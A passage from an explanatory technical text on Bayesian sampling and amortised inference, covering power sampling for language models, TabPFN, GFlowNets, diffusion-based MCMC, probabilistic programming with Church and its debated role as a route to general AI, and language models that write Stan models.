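A closer approximation to the target can make the answers worse. Talwar and colleagues fine-tuned models to match the power distribution directly. One fine-tuned model scored higher than with any other method, and another trailed Power-SMC on mathematics. A third, Qwen2.5-7B-Base, collapsed into very short answers. Every extra token multiplies an answer's probability by a number below 1, and raising the probability to a power magnifies this penalty. Fine-tuning is an approximation and may have exaggerated the collapse, but the preference for short answers is a property of the target. The less accurate samplers scored better partly because they did not reproduce this preference.

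The power distribution also raises the probability of each derivation to the power $\alpha$ separately, even when several derivations reach the same answer. Suppose that "ab" in the two-token example is a wrong answer, while "ba", "bb" and "bc" are three ways of reaching the right one. The model gives the right answer a probability of 60% and the wrong answer 40%. The wrong answer's probability rises to 57% at $\alpha = 2$ and 84% at $\alpha = 4$.

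Yang, Sun and Ma (2026), in *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers*, measured how much this can lower scores. They drew eight answers per problem and took a vote with either equal weights or weights of $p(x)^3$, which correspond to $\alpha = 4$. The weighted vote scored lower in seven of nine settings. The largest drop was from 34.1% to 15.7%, for a small Nemotron model on olympiad-style problems. With only eight draws, a single answer can dominate the weighted vote, so these scores may differ from those of exact power sampling, but the conflict in the two-token example would remain even with an exact sampler. A Bayesian would marginalise out the derivation, summing the probabilities of all routes to each answer before comparing the answers.

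## Experiments with networks trained to do the sampling

A Markov chain must be run from scratch for each new dataset, even if the problem is nearly the same as an earlier one. Amortised inference instead trains a neural network once on many inference problems of the same kind, so that it can solve each later problem in a few evaluations. If training takes $C$ hours of computation and each later problem takes $c$ hours, then solving $n$ problems takes an average of $C/n + c$ hours per problem. For large $n$, this can be far less than a Markov chain needs, provided that the network's results are accurate.

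### Learning Bayesian predictions from simulated data

Suppose a box holds equal numbers of two kinds of coin. One kind lands heads 80% of the time and the other 20%. Someone draws a coin at random, tosses it once and gets heads. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the coin is of the first kind is now 0.8, so the probability of heads on the next toss is $0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.68$.

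A network can learn this number without applying Bayes' rule. A computer simulates millions of draws from the box, with two tosses each. The network receives the first toss and outputs a probability that the second will land heads. The penalty is log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the network gave to the actual result. Among simulated coins that land heads first, 68% land heads again, so an answer of 0.68 has the lowest average loss, 0.627. An answer of 0.8, the probability of heads for the likelier kind of coin, would have an average loss of 0.667.

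Müller, Hollmann and colleagues (2021), in *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference*, turned this into a general method, the prior-fitted network. Each training example is a whole simulated dataset $D$ with one label $y$ hidden, and the network $q$ has to predict that label from its input $x$ and the rest of the data. The average loss splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[-\log q(y \mid x, D)\right] = \mathbb{E}_{x,D}\left[-\sum_y p(y \mid x, D)\log p(y \mid x, D)\right] + \mathbb{E}_{x,D}\left[\sum_y p(y \mid x, D)\log\frac{p(y \mid x, D)}{q(y \mid x, D)}\right].$$

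Here $p(y \mid x, D)$ is the exact Bayesian prediction under the prior that generated the simulations. The first term doesn't depend on the network. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is never negative and is zero only when $q$ equals $p$. Minimising log loss therefore trains the network to approximate the Bayesian prediction, in which all the unknowns are already marginalised out.

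The method only requires simulating from the prior, whereas a Markov chain must evaluate prior times likelihood. But the derivation identifies the best network without guaranteeing that training finds it. The loss is also an average over simulated datasets, so a kind of dataset that turns up once in a million simulations contributes about a millionth of the training signal. The network can be badly wrong about such datasets with almost no effect on the loss.

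Müller and colleagues tested the method on Gaussian processes, which are priors over functions. When a Gaussian process's settings are fixed, the posterior has an exact formula. The network's predictions and intervals were almost indistinguishable from the exact ones, and remained very close for datasets of up to 2,000 examples. When the settings are unknown, there is no exact formula. In that case, the network's predictions were closer to the right ones than those of the standard approximations, and it produced them 1,000 to 8,000 times faster than a self-tuning version of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, not counting the time spent training the network.

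Hidden Markov models allow a similar check, because forward filtering gives the exact answer. In *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (2025), small transformers, the type of network behind language models, learned to track a hidden state. They were trained on sequences of 20 observations, and at that length the uncertainty in their predictions matched the exact value almost perfectly. On sequences of 30 and 50 observations, the error grew steadily with position. In *Universal priors* (2026), a transformer also came very close to the exact Bayesian estimator, on priors simple enough for that estimator to be computed. On inputs longer than those in training, it behaved as if it had raised the likelihood to some power, the kind of distortion a temperature causes.

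### Prior-fitted networks on real tables

The most widely used prior-fitted network is TabPFN, which predicts one column of a table from the others. Its training data are entirely synthetic. According to *Accurate predictions of properties of energetic materials with tabular foundation models* (2026), they come from randomly constructed models of cause and effect, meant to resemble the variety of real tables. The user supplies a table, and the network predicts the missing entries without further training.

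The first version of TabPFN handled 1,000 rows and 100 columns. The latest, described in Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), has 220 million parameters and handles a million rows and 6,000 columns. It ranks first on TabArena, a benchmark of 51 datasets. Its lead there over AutoGluon, a system that tunes and combines many models, is 130 Elo points, which under the usual Elo formula means winning about 68% of comparisons. It also takes a fifth of the time AutoGluon does. It ranks first on ScoringBench too, which grades the whole predicted distribution and not just the best guess.

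Results are weaker when the test data differ in kind from the training rows. BeyondArena includes tasks such as predicting outcomes at a hospital absent from the table, or at a later date. TabPFN-3.5 ranks first overall, but ordinary neural networks, tuned and combined for each dataset, do better on the grouped, time-ordered and very large tables. Prior Labs reports that TabPFN-3.5 matches the best alternatives on grouped and time-ordered tables of up to 100,000 rows.

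Part of the improvement over earlier versions came from changing the prior. Prior Labs adjusted the simulator to produce more wide tables, more columns with many categories and more grouped data, all areas where earlier models of this type had lagged. This is sensible engineering, but it means the prior is tuned to benchmark results, much as the temperature of a cold posterior is. The predicted probabilities are approximately Bayesian for the simulator's synthetic tables, and how well they suit a particular real table has to be tested.

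*On the Uncertainty Quantification Ability of Tabular Foundation Models* (Johnson, Ben-Jacob and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the choice of prior can matter. It compares an earlier version, TabPFN-2.5, with Gaussian processes on known functions. Each method had to give a 95% interval for every prediction. The score, where lower is better, is the width of the interval plus 40 times the distance by which the true value falls outside it, in units of the output's standard deviation. All rows below are for the lower of two noise levels.

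| Function | Inputs | Training points | Gaussian process | TabPFN-2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Griewank | 10 | 100 | 0.111 | 2.460 |
| Griewank | 10 | 400 | 0.033 | 0.469 |
| Wing weight | 10 | 400 | 0.033 | 0.082 |
| Buckling | 4 | 40 | 1.567 | 0.656 |
| Rosenbrock | 10 | 400 | 1.588 | 0.500 |

The Gaussian process assumes a certain kind of smoothness. Griewank's function has it, so the Gaussian process needs very little data there, and TabPFN's score is 22 times worse. When the assumption fails, the Gaussian process can be badly overconfident. On the buckling problem, its intervals had an average width of only 0.044, and nearly all of its score came from the penalty for intervals that missed the true value. TabPFN's intervals were 15 times wider and almost always contained the true value. Nobody can compute the exact posterior under TabPFN's prior, so these scores can't be used to tell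 whether its errors come from a poor prior or a poor approximation to the posterior.

### Building an object in proportion to its reward

A prior-fitted network gives predictions, but sometimes we want samples of the unknowns themselves, such as a molecule, a causal graph or a chain of reasoning. A generative flow network, or GFlowNet, builds such an object one step at a time. It is trained to make the probability of ending with object $x$ proportional to a reward $R(x)$. If the reward is prior times likelihood, the finished objects are posterior samples.

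The difficulty is that a choice made early must reflect the rewards of everything that could follow. Whitammer, Bengio and colleagues (2022), in *Trajectory balance*, derived a condition that deals with this for one complete path $\tau$ at a time:

$$Z\,P_F(\tau) = R(x)\,P_B(\tau \mid x).$$

$P_F(\tau)$ is the probability that the network takes the path $\tau$, computed as a product over its steps. $Z$ is a single learned number that should end up equal to the normalising constant, the sum of all rewards. $P_B(\tau \mid x)$ divides the credit for $x$ among the paths that lead to it, and sums to one over those paths. Summing both sides over all paths to $x$ therefore gives $Z\,P_F(x) = R(x)$, which is the goal.

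In the car example, the network could start with no faults and repeatedly either add a fault or stop. The rewards are the products of prior and likelihood: 0.0171 for neither fault, 0.0855 for the battery only, 0.0450 for the tank only and 0.0050 for both. The network can reach "both" in two orders, so suppose that each gets half the credit. These step probabilities then satisfy the condition with $Z = 0.1526$:

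| Faults so far | Stop | Add flat battery | Add empty tank |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.112 | 0.577 | 0.311 |
| Battery | 0.972 | | 0.028 |
| Tank | 0.947 | 0.053 | |

For the path that adds the battery and then the tank, the left side is $0.1526 \times 0.577 \times 0.028 = 0.0025$, which is half of 0.0050. The probability of adding the battery first is 0.577 rather than 0.560 because it includes paths that go on to "both".

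Each training step samples a path and adjusts the network to reduce the squared difference between the logarithms of the two sides. Whitammer and colleagues proved that if this loss is zero on every complete path, the network samples exactly in proportion to the reward. The paths can come from any source, including old samples and human demonstrations, without the importance weights that many other methods need.

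### Posterior samples from a language model

A language model writes from left to right, but many questions need text that fits what comes later. Hu, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Amortizing intractable inference in large language models*, treat reasoning this way. Given a question $X$ and an answer $Y$, the unknown is the chain of reasoning $W$ that connects them, and its posterior is

$$p(W \mid X, Y) \propto p(XWY),$$

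where the language model itself supplies the probability of the combined text. They fine-tuned models with a GFlowNet loss to write $W$ directly. Each text has only one left-to-right path, so $P_B$ is always 1.

They first asked a model with 6 billion parameters for uniformly random whole numbers up to 100. Its answers were far from uniform, with a KL divergence of 3.37. Fine-tuning reduced this to about 0.0001. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught the model to give valid numbers but left the distribution skewed, because every valid number earned the same reward and a more even spread earned nothing extra.

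They also trained a smaller model to continue sentences according to the power distribution. This model found more probable sentences than standard search methods did, and its samples were more varied. They trained another model to fill in the missing fourth sentence of a five-sentence story. GPT-4 rated its sentences 3.4 on average, compared with 2.7 for supervised fine-tuning and 2.4 for prompting.

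The largest gains were in arithmetic. The model had to break sums into steps for a calculator that accepts only two numbers at a time. Training used sums of three or four numbers. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Method | Three numbers | Four numbers | Five numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting with 20 examples | 35.5 | 21.0 | 10.5 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 72.1 | 19.6 | 12.8 |
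| Reinforcement learning (PPO) | 30.6 | 13.7 | 5.6 |
| GFlowNet fine-tuning | 95.2 | 75.4 | 40.7 |

The GFlowNet did much better than the alternatives on longer sums but still got most sums of five numbers wrong. Its advantage also depended on the amount of labelled data. In classifying film reviews as subjective or objective, the GFlowNet beat supervised fine-tuning 81.1% to 69.1% with 20 labelled reviews, but trailed it slightly with 50.

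These scores show that the samples were useful, but not that they followed the posterior. Of the targets here, only uniform random numbers are easy to check. In the arithmetic experiment, Hu and colleagues also began with 50 worked demonstrations in the store of training paths, so the network did not have to discover by itself what a good solution looks like. They call exploration an open problem, especially for more complex unknowns.

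### The modes still have to be found

Yoshua Bengio, whose research group developed GFlowNets, writes in the abstract of a talk, *GFlowNets for Bayesian Inference*, that unlike MCMC, a GFlowNet "does not suffer from the problem of mixing between modes". This is true of a trained network, which builds every object from the beginning and so can sample from one mode and then another without crossing the improbable region between them. Bengio adds that the network needs an exploratory training policy to discover the modes, so much of the difficulty moves to training.

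Suppose the network in the car example has almost never added the tank during training. It could learn $Z = 0.1026$, stopping at once with probability 0.167 and adding only the battery with probability 0.833. Both paths then satisfy trajectory balance exactly, so their loss is zero even though the network is missing 33% of the posterior. If it still adds the tank once in a million attempts, the loss on that path is about 170, but the average loss is only 0.00017. The training curve would look normal. The estimate of $Z$ is a third too low, but in a real problem nobody knows the true value to compare it with.

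Dall'Antonia, da Silva and colleagues (2025), in *Boosted GFlowNets*, describe this feedback in general. If $Q$ is the probability that training samples a path to a hard-to-reach mode, the average loss is

$$(1-Q)\,L_{\text{easy}} + Q\,L_{\text{hard}}.$$

Once the network has fitted the easy modes, only the second term remains, and it shrinks with $Q$ however large $L_{\text{hard}}$ is. In their experiments, the error of a single network levelled off at this stage. They then trained further networks on the part of the reward the earlier ones missed, and the error fell again. *Avoid What You Know* (2026) uses a second network to search for high-reward regions that the first rarely visits.

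*Mixture of GFlowNets* (Younis, Viviano and colleagues, 2026), which Bengio also co-authored, tests the problem directly. The paper points out that if a network reaches a mode with probability $\epsilon$, finding it takes about $1/\epsilon$ attempts. This number grows exponentially with the number of unlikely steps on the way to the mode. Ten steps with a 5% chance each would take about $10^{13}$ attempts. Larger batches help little, because every path in the batch comes from the same network.

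One remedy trains up to 64 networks at once, with a classifier that assigns each a share of the reward. If network $k$ targets $R(x) f_k(x)$ and the shares $f_k(x)$ add up to one at every $x$, then mixing the networks in proportion to their values of $Z$ restores the original target. In a test with four networks and 1,024 modes, the mixture was almost uniform over the modes, as it should have been, with a KL divergence of 0.00015. So GFlowNets can weight modes correctly once they have found them.

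Finding the optima was harder in a plant-breeding task based on a genetic map of wheat. The task has 1,024 optimal designs, and the budget was 262 million sampled paths. With 64 networks, the best version of the mixture, which also passes samples between networks, found 39% of the optima, while independent networks found 31% and networks that pooled their gradients found 20%. The optima differ in reward, so even a correct sampler would visit some of them rarely. Exhaustive search would still have beaten every network here, because a design consists of 20 yes-or-no choices. That gives only about a million designs, and the same budget could have checked each one 250 times. Exhaustive search is infeasible for the larger problems for which people want GFlowNets.

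The best argument for learned samplers is that they can generalise. If the modes found so far follow a pattern, a network may infer where others lie, whereas a Markov chain does not learn such patterns. Younis and colleagues built some test problems with patterned modes, including one in which a parity rule scatters the modes and leaves no gradient to follow. The cooperating networks kept their coverage there, while the other methods lost up to 90% of theirs. But on a landscape with a few tiny, isolated modes, adding networks did not help any method, because the hard part was reaching any mode at all.

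### Diffusion paths as long jumps

A learned sampler can also work inside an exact Markov chain, which corrects the network's errors. *Exact Global MCMC with Denoising Diffusion* (Hill, 2026) uses a diffusion model to propose long jumps. Starting from the current state $x$, the algorithm adds noise in several hundred small steps until little trace of $x$ remains. The network then removes the noise step by step to produce a new state $x'$, possibly in a different mode.

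The network is imperfect, so the algorithm applies the Metropolis–Hastings rule to the whole path. Write $N$ for the probability density of the noising steps and $G$ for that of the network's denoising steps. The path $\tau$ belongs to $x$ and the path $\tau'$ to $x'$, and both share the same noisy endpoint. The acceptance ratio is

$$a = \frac{\pi(x')\,N(\tau' \mid x')\,G(\tau)}{\pi(x)\,N(\tau \mid x)\,G(\tau')}.$$

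Every step is Gaussian with a known mean and variance, so the computer can evaluate each term, and the normalising constant of $\pi$ cancels. The chain has the right long-run distribution for any network. A poor network only makes the chain reject proposals more often. Between jumps, the chain explores nearby points with ordinary Langevin steps.

Training needs samples from the target, which the user doesn't have. Hill gets them from short Langevin chains with scattered starting points. Each chain settles in some mode, and the proportion of samples in each mode can be wrong. In a 256-dimensional test, two narrow Gaussians with weights of 1/3 and 2/3 were 320 units apart, too far for any local chain to cross between them. The training samples fell about equally in both. The corrected chain gave the smaller mode a weight of $0.345 \pm 0.014$ and accepted 39% of its jumps.

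The largest test used the 550-dimensional posterior of a Bayesian neural network. In each round, the sampler made 31 proposals and chose one of them or the current state. It moved in 13% of rounds with 640 noise levels, and in 28% with 2,560. Hill also ran an earlier method, diffusive Gibbs sampling, which adds noise in a single step and uses a Langevin chain to remove it. At its published settings, it accepted fewer than one in 10,000 of its global jumps, so in effect it made only local moves.

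A 13% rate for global moves in 550 dimensions is an achievement, but this test does not show that the jumps were needed, because Hill found that local Langevin sampling already covers this posterior. A chain with jumps reached the right region in 18 to 36 seconds, while a tuned Langevin chain took 99. But with 512 chains on one processor, the Langevin method was at least three times faster. The methods did not differ reliably in how well their samples predicted new data.

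The sampler also needs a lot of computation. One round with 640 noise levels takes about 20,000 evaluations of a network with 305 million parameters to update 550 weights. Training took about 280 hours of processor time. The trained sampler saves 63 to 81 seconds per chain, so it would take 12,000 to 16,000 single-chain runs on the same posterior to recover the training time. A new dataset has a new posterior and would need new training, whereas TabPFN can reuse its training across many datasets.

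### How errors come to light

Hill's acceptance rate also serves as an error check, because the network's implausible proposals are rejected. Users of samplers without an acceptance step have to look for errors in other ways.

Calibration is the usual check for a prior-fitted network. Researchers draw unknowns from the prior, simulate data, and count how often the network's 90% intervals contain the true values. This detects overconfidence, but a network can pass without using the data. In the car example, a network that gives a flat battery a probability of 10% every morning is perfectly calibrated over all mornings, although the correct probability is 59% when the car fails to start. Comparing its log loss with that of a better network would reveal the flaw. Both checks average over simulated data, so a complete failure on one dataset in 10,000 would barely change either result.

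If the sampler reports the probability $q(x)$ of each of its samples, as a language model does, one can compute importance weights $w = R(x)/q(x)$. Reweighting corrects the averages, and the effective sample size,

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2},$$

measures how uneven the weights are. Cherradi, Janati El Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Entropic Mirror Monte Carlo*, note that the error of reweighted averages can grow exponentially with the mismatch between sampler and target, which limits the correction in high dimensions.

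Weights also cannot reveal a mode that the sampler never draws from. Cherradi and colleagues use the example of an equal mixture of unit Gaussians at 0 and 10. If a sampler has learned only the Gaussian at 0, the target's density near 0 is half the sampler's, so the weights are almost identical and 5,000 draws have an effective sample size of 5,000. The chance that at least one draw lands past the midpoint is about 1 in 700. The average weight is half what it should be, but only someone who knows the normalising constant could tell.

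Hill's acceptance step also fails to reveal missing modes. If the training samples omit a mode, the network almost never proposes it, but jumps between the other modes can still be accepted at a healthy rate. The chain is still guaranteed to converge eventually, though this may take as long as it would for a local chain. Hill calls this limitation strict and says that all learned samplers share it.

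### Unfamiliar data and hard posteriors

Bayes' rule gives an answer for any data that the prior allows, however surprising, whereas a trained network has learned only from its training data. The transformers that tracked a hidden state drifted on longer sequences, and Hu's model fell from 95% to 41% as sums grew from three numbers to five. A Markov chain does not have this weakness, because it evaluates the prior and likelihood on the data at hand. It may be slow, but unfamiliar data do not in themselves make it slower. A trained network's fast answers are least tested in unfamiliar situations, where careful weighing of hypotheses matters most.

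Training a network cannot avoid the exponential time that hard posteriors require either, because the hardness theorems also apply to networks trained in polynomial time. If the task were to invert a one-way function, the exact Bayesian answer would still minimise the log loss, but in practice the loss would level off while the network's outputs were still no better than guesses.

Amortisation therefore helps when many questions share a structure that a network can feasibly learn. Questions about tables of data evidently do, at least in part. Even then, a network that runs a fixed number of evaluations uses as much computation on an easy question as on a hard one. Some designs now allow more computation when a question is asked. Prior Labs offers a version of TabPFN-3.5 that computes for longer before it answers, which adds 20 Elo points on BeyondArena. Hill's chain can run for as long as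 the user likes, so errors in the network's proposals slow it down but don't make it less accurate, provided the training samples covered the modes.

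## The record of probabilistic programs as a route to general AI

Stan, JAGS and NIMBLE let statisticians write a model and leave the sampling to software. Around 2008, a group at MIT proposed the same division of labour for AI as a whole. A machine would store its knowledge as programs that make random choices, and one general inference engine would compute answers to questions about any of them.

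### Models as programs

The group's language, Church, adds random choices to the programming language Lisp. Goodman, Mansinghka and colleagues (2012), in *Church*, a paper first presented in 2008, treat running a program as drawing a sample from the prior. A query draws a sample from only those runs that meet a condition. The car that will not start takes a few lines:

```
(query
  (define battery-flat (flip 0.10))
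  (define tank-empty (flip 0.05))
  (define fails-to-start
    (if tank-empty true
        (if battery-flat (flip 0.90) (flip 0.02))))
  battery-flat
  fails-to-start)
```

The definitions make up the generative model. The last two lines contain the question (whether the battery is flat) and the observation (that the car failed to start). Repeated queries return "true" 59.3% of the time, in agreement with Bayes' rule.

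Church is universal, meaning it can express any process a computer can simulate. A model can contain an unlimited number of hidden causes, or other agents that reason by running their own queries. Goodman and colleagues wrote a hidden Markov model with no fixed number of states in fewer than 20 lines. Users don't have to write inference code, because the same engine runs every program.

In his doctoral thesis, *Natively Probabilistic Computation* (2009), Mansinghka planned a complete system around this idea, from chips made of random circuits to programs that learn other programs. He summed up the lesson as "Don't calculate probabilities; sample good guesses." *A Lambda-Calculus Foundation for Universal Probabilistic Programming* (2015) lists Venture, Anglican and Web Church among the languages descended from Church.

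### How one engine handles every program

*Algorithms for inference*, a chapter of an online textbook that teaches with Church, compares three possible engines on a small puzzle. Three independent events each have probability 0.1. At least two of them happened. Did the first one happen?

Rejection sampling reruns the program until the condition holds. It holds in 2.8% of runs, so each sample takes about 36 runs. If each event has probability 0.01, each sample takes about 3,400 runs. Enumeration lists all eight possible runs and gives the exact answer whatever the probabilities are, but the list doubles with each additional random choice.

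The third engine is Metropolis–Hastings. Its state is a complete run of the program, recorded as a list of its random choices. Each step changes one choice, updates whatever depends on it, and accepts or rejects the result. This works for any program, but it can mix badly even here. To get from "first and second event" to "first and third", the chain has to pass through the state where all three happened. If each step redraws one event at random, the chain enters that state about once in 30 steps when the events have probability 0.1, and once in 300 when they have probability 0.01. As the events get rarer, the program runs just as fast but its samples become less reliable.

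The chapter also applies this engine to a chain of ten bits in which neighbouring bits tend to have the same value. The engine changes one bit at a time and does not use the chain structure.

### The case for the programme

Supporters value probabilistic programs mainly for what they can represent and how little data they need. ProbComp (2026), a project that builds on MIT's tools, describes its aim as "scaling AI the human way" and as an alternative route to artificial general intelligence (AGI). Its programs come partly from engineers, partly from data and partly from descriptions in ordinary language. The project says these programs can report what they know, what they don't know and why, and learn from one or a few examples. It also says its platforms need about one-twentieth as many lines of code as programs handwritten by experts and run at least as fast.

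Engineers can also build and test a program in parts. Suppose the driver moves somewhere colder, where the battery is flat on 20% of mornings instead of 10%. Changing that one number in the program raises the probability of a flat battery, given that the car fails to start, from 59% to 77%. A network trained on mornings in the old town would need new data or retraining, unless its designers had made climate an input.

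Supporters draw their most ambitious evidence from the human mind. People learn a new word or tool from very few examples, with a brain that uses tens of watts. *Probabilistic Physics Digital Twin for Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) describes an influential model by Battaglia and colleagues of how people judge physical scenes. The model samples the uncertain properties of a scene, such as the forces on its objects, simulates what would happen in each case and combines the outcomes to predict people's judgements.

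Humans draw rich conclusions from little data, so worst-case hardness theorems do not make this impossible for a modest physical system. Human ability is weaker evidence for universal sampling, because a brain could produce the same judgements with fast guesses learned over a lifetime, as in amortised inference. Nobody has shown that the brain gives rare hypotheses their correct weights.

### Learning to draw letters

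The best-known success of the programme is Bayesian Program Learning. Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum built it to learn handwritten characters from one example each (*Human-level concept learning through probabilistic program induction*, 2015). Their dataset, Omniglot, has images and pen-stroke recordings of 1,623 characters from 50 alphabets.

The model treats a character as a small program for drawing it. The program first chooses a number of strokes. It builds each stroke from simpler pen movements and positions it relative to earlier strokes, for example starting at the end of one. Running the program adds small variations in movement, scale and position, then turns the strokes into ink. If $\psi$ is the program for a character, $\theta^{(m)}$ the strokes of its $m$-th drawing and $I^{(m)}$ the resulting image, the model is

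$$P(\psi, \theta, I) = P(\psi) \prod_{m=1}^{M} P(I^{(m)} \mid \theta^{(m)})\, P(\theta^{(m)} \mid \psi).$$

The probabilities of movements and positions come from 30 background alphabets, which do not appear in the tests.

To recover the strokes from an image, Lake and colleagues used fast methods designed for line drawings rather than a universal inference engine. These methods proposed ways of splitting the image into strokes, and numerical optimisation and local search then improved the best candidates. This produced a short list of weighted programs. In one published example, the best program has a log probability of −505 and the next −593. If these are natural logarithms, the best program is about $10^{38}$ times as probable, so the list effectively contains a single explanation. The model scores programs in a Bayesian way, but its inference is closer to a well-guided search than to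 posterior sampling.

The main test was to match one image of a new character to the same character among 20 from the same alphabet. Random guessing gives a 95% error rate. The table combines the 2015 results with those in a later review, *The Omniglot challenge* (Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum, 2019). "Enlarged" training data include rotated characters, which are counted as new characters.

| Method | Errors, 30 background alphabets | Errors, 5 background alphabets | Errors, enlarged training data |
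|---|---|---|---|
| People | 4.5% | | |
| Bayesian Program Learning | 3.3% | 4.0–4.3% | |
| Convolutional network (2015) | 13.5% | 22–24% | |
| Siamese network (2015) | | | 8.0% |
| Prototypical network | 13.7% | 30.1% | 6.0% |
| Attentive recurrent comparator | | | 1.5% |

Errors rose to 14.0% when the program could not build characters from several strokes. The full model could also draw new examples of a character. Judges correctly told these from human-drawn ones 52% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, and 59% of the time when they could watch the character being drawn.

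By 2019, a network had beaten people and Bayesian Program Learning at recognition, but only with enlarged training data. On the original data, a leading network still made four times as many errors as the Bayesian model, and no new algorithm had been applied to all five of the original tasks, which include drawing new examples and inventing new characters. This supports the claim that a good generative model can learn from less data. The comparison was uneven, though, because the Bayesian model learned from recorded pen strokes while the networks had only images. Its designers also knew in advance that people write characters with strokes. Nobody can specify the generating process so neatly for most of what a general intelligence has to understand.

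### Early objections to universal inference

A post titled *Church* started a debate about the language on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI. One commenter wrote that "separation of model from inference algorithm seems like a terrible idea". The commenter argued that people write special algorithms for particular models because inference is otherwise intractable, and that they often accept a worse model to get fast inference. Another commenter pointed out that even a linear model with 20 parameters could require expertise in MCMC, and expected general programs to be much slower.

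Defenders largely accepted the technical point. One replied that universal methods were "very limited", but that they offered conceptual clarity and let people try a complex model immediately, even if inference was inefficient. Writing both the model and its inference algorithm by hand, he or she said, took much longer. Another agreed that turning complex models into tractable ones was mostly an open problem. When a commenter raised NP-hardness, the answer was that the problems people care about might be easier, and that inference without extreme probabilities is easy. That answer relies on Dagum and Luby's result, which helps much less when there are many observations.

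Mansinghka's thesis had already moved beyond a single inference engine. Because Gibbs sampling fails on strongly coupled Ising models, he developed a systematic search that builds a sample one variable at a time and learns from its rejections. On a simulated medical network with 20 diseases and 30 symptoms, the version without this learning rejected almost every sample. ProbComp now says that large-scale work requires combinations of deep learning, sequential Monte Carlo, MCMC, variational inference and dynamic programming.

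This partly answers the objection. A user can still write the model separately from the inference algorithm if the software selects a suitable one, as NIMBLE did when it grouped correlated parameters. But somebody has to supply the algorithms, and the software has to identify where each one applies, so the goal is now a good set of algorithms rather than one engine for every model.

Another early discussion raised a more practical doubt about uses. Someone asked for a problem on which scaling up Bayesian computation with MCMC was dramatically better than the alternatives, as deep learning had been on image recognition. A contributor who had invested a lot in MCMC, and would have liked to give a different answer, knew of few. He still valued being able to fit exactly the model one wants, especially in social science, but had lost interest for lack of valuable applications. Another participant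 offered an exception, saying that sampling the settings of the Gaussian processes that guide automated experiments improves results substantially. These are individual forum replies rather than a survey.

### Searching through all programs

A universal language can also describe a learner that considers every possible program. Solomonoff induction, an ideal theory of prediction from the 1960s, gives each program $p$ a prior weight of $2^{-|p|}$, where $|p|$ is its length in bits. The probability of observing the data $x$ is then the total weight of the programs whose output begins with $x$:

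$$M(x) = \sum_{p \,:\, U(p) \text{ begins with } x} 2^{-|p|}.$$

Here $U$ is a fixed universal computer. Shorter explanations get more weight, and every computable pattern gets some. But no algorithm can compute $M(x)$ exactly, because none can determine in general which programs will ever produce the required output.

Limiting the length and running time of the programs makes the sum finite. Church can express this limited version as a query that generates random program text, runs it and conditions on the output. Mansinghka used such a query to find expressions equal to 24. Larger searches quickly become infeasible, since there are $2^{100}$ programs of 100 bits. The likelihood does little to guide a Markov chain that edits one symbol at a time, because most edits to a correct program break it, and a nearly correct program may produce output that looks nothing like the data. The parity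 equations that a bit-flipping chain fails on are a small example of the same problem.

People on LessWrong argued over whether such approximations could matter in practice. A sceptic pointed out that the problem remains NP-hard after restricting the search to fast programs or to circuits, and that even finding the best neural network is hard. One reply was that a learner only needs a solution that is good enough for the computation it takes, and that gradient descent finds such solutions remarkably often. The sceptic also questioned whether a successful learner has to approximate Bayesian inference, since some theories of learning give guarantees without a prior.

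Gradient descent turned out to be the important difference between neural networks and probabilistic programs. A neural network is also a kind of program, but a small change to its weights usually changes its output only a little, so the gradient shows how to improve millions of weights at once. Program text has no such gradient, and deep learning gave up searching over all programs in exchange for a search that computers can carry out.

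### The argument against transformers

In *Can you get AGI from a Transformer?*, written in 2020 soon after the release of the language model GPT-3, Steven Byrnes argued for a system that searches through combinations of generative models for one that explains its observations, as he thinks the human neocortex does. Such a system can keep searching when no explanation fits, much as a person may suddenly see a camouflaged animal after staring at a picture for a minute.

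Byrnes also argued that it is simpler to model how causes produce effects than to model the inverse. Predicting what an arrangement of lenses will do is fairly easy, but going directly from a desired microscope to the right arrangement is much harder because the answer varies so much with the request. A system that learns the forward direction should therefore need less data and cope better with new situations. It can also use the same models to plan and to work out what would have happened otherwise.

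Byrnes suggested that GPT-3 had learned to imitate this kind of inference within the range of its training data. He thought the imitation would need far more data to form new concepts, would be limited in how long it could compute by its fixed number of layers, and would fail strangely in unusual cases. He stated very low confidence in all this, and in 2023 added a warning not to assume he still agreed with it.

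The limit on thinking time did not last, because a language model that writes out its reasoning can compute for as long as it keeps writing. The point about inefficient use of data has held up better. These models still train on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, but companies had enough text to train them anyway.

The general-purpose AI systems of 2026 came from neural networks trained by gradient descent. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a November report from the evaluation organisation METR, measures how long a task, in skilled human working time, a model can complete half of the time. On mostly software tasks, that length rose from about an hour in March 2025 to as much as 27 hours for the best public models, and it was doubling about every 3.6 months. No system built on universal probabilistic inference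 comes close to that range.

### Language models that write probabilistic programs

Language models have since taken over some of the work that limited probabilistic programming. Domke (2025), in *Large Language Bayes*, starts from a plain description of a problem. A language model writes many candidate models in Stan, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo samples each one's posterior, and a weighted average combines the results. If $t$ is the description, $x$ the data, $m$ a candidate model and $z$ the quantity to predict, the target is

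$$p(z \mid x, t) = \sum_m p(m \mid x, t)\, p(z \mid x, m), \qquad p(m \mid x, t) \propto p(m \mid t)\, p(x \mid m).$$

The language model supplies the prior over models, $p(m \mid t)$. Each candidate model is then weighted by $p(x \mid m)$, the probability it assigns to the data.

In one test, a user had recorded rain on 8 of 22 days and wanted a forecast for the next day. Rainy days came in runs, and the last three days had been wet. The language model wrote 1,024 programs in 10 to 15 minutes, and 960 of them worked. Each working program ran two chains of 10,000 iterations, or about 19 million iterations in all, which is feasible because the models are small. Weighting the programs equally gave a 57% chance of rain. Bayesian weighting gave 79%, and nearly all of that came from one program that allowed for patterns over several days.

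| Problem | Programs written | Programs that worked | Bayesian weights compared with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A candidate's popularity from polls | 1,024 | 568 | Little obvious benefit |
| City temperatures | 1,024 | 736 | Not obviously better |
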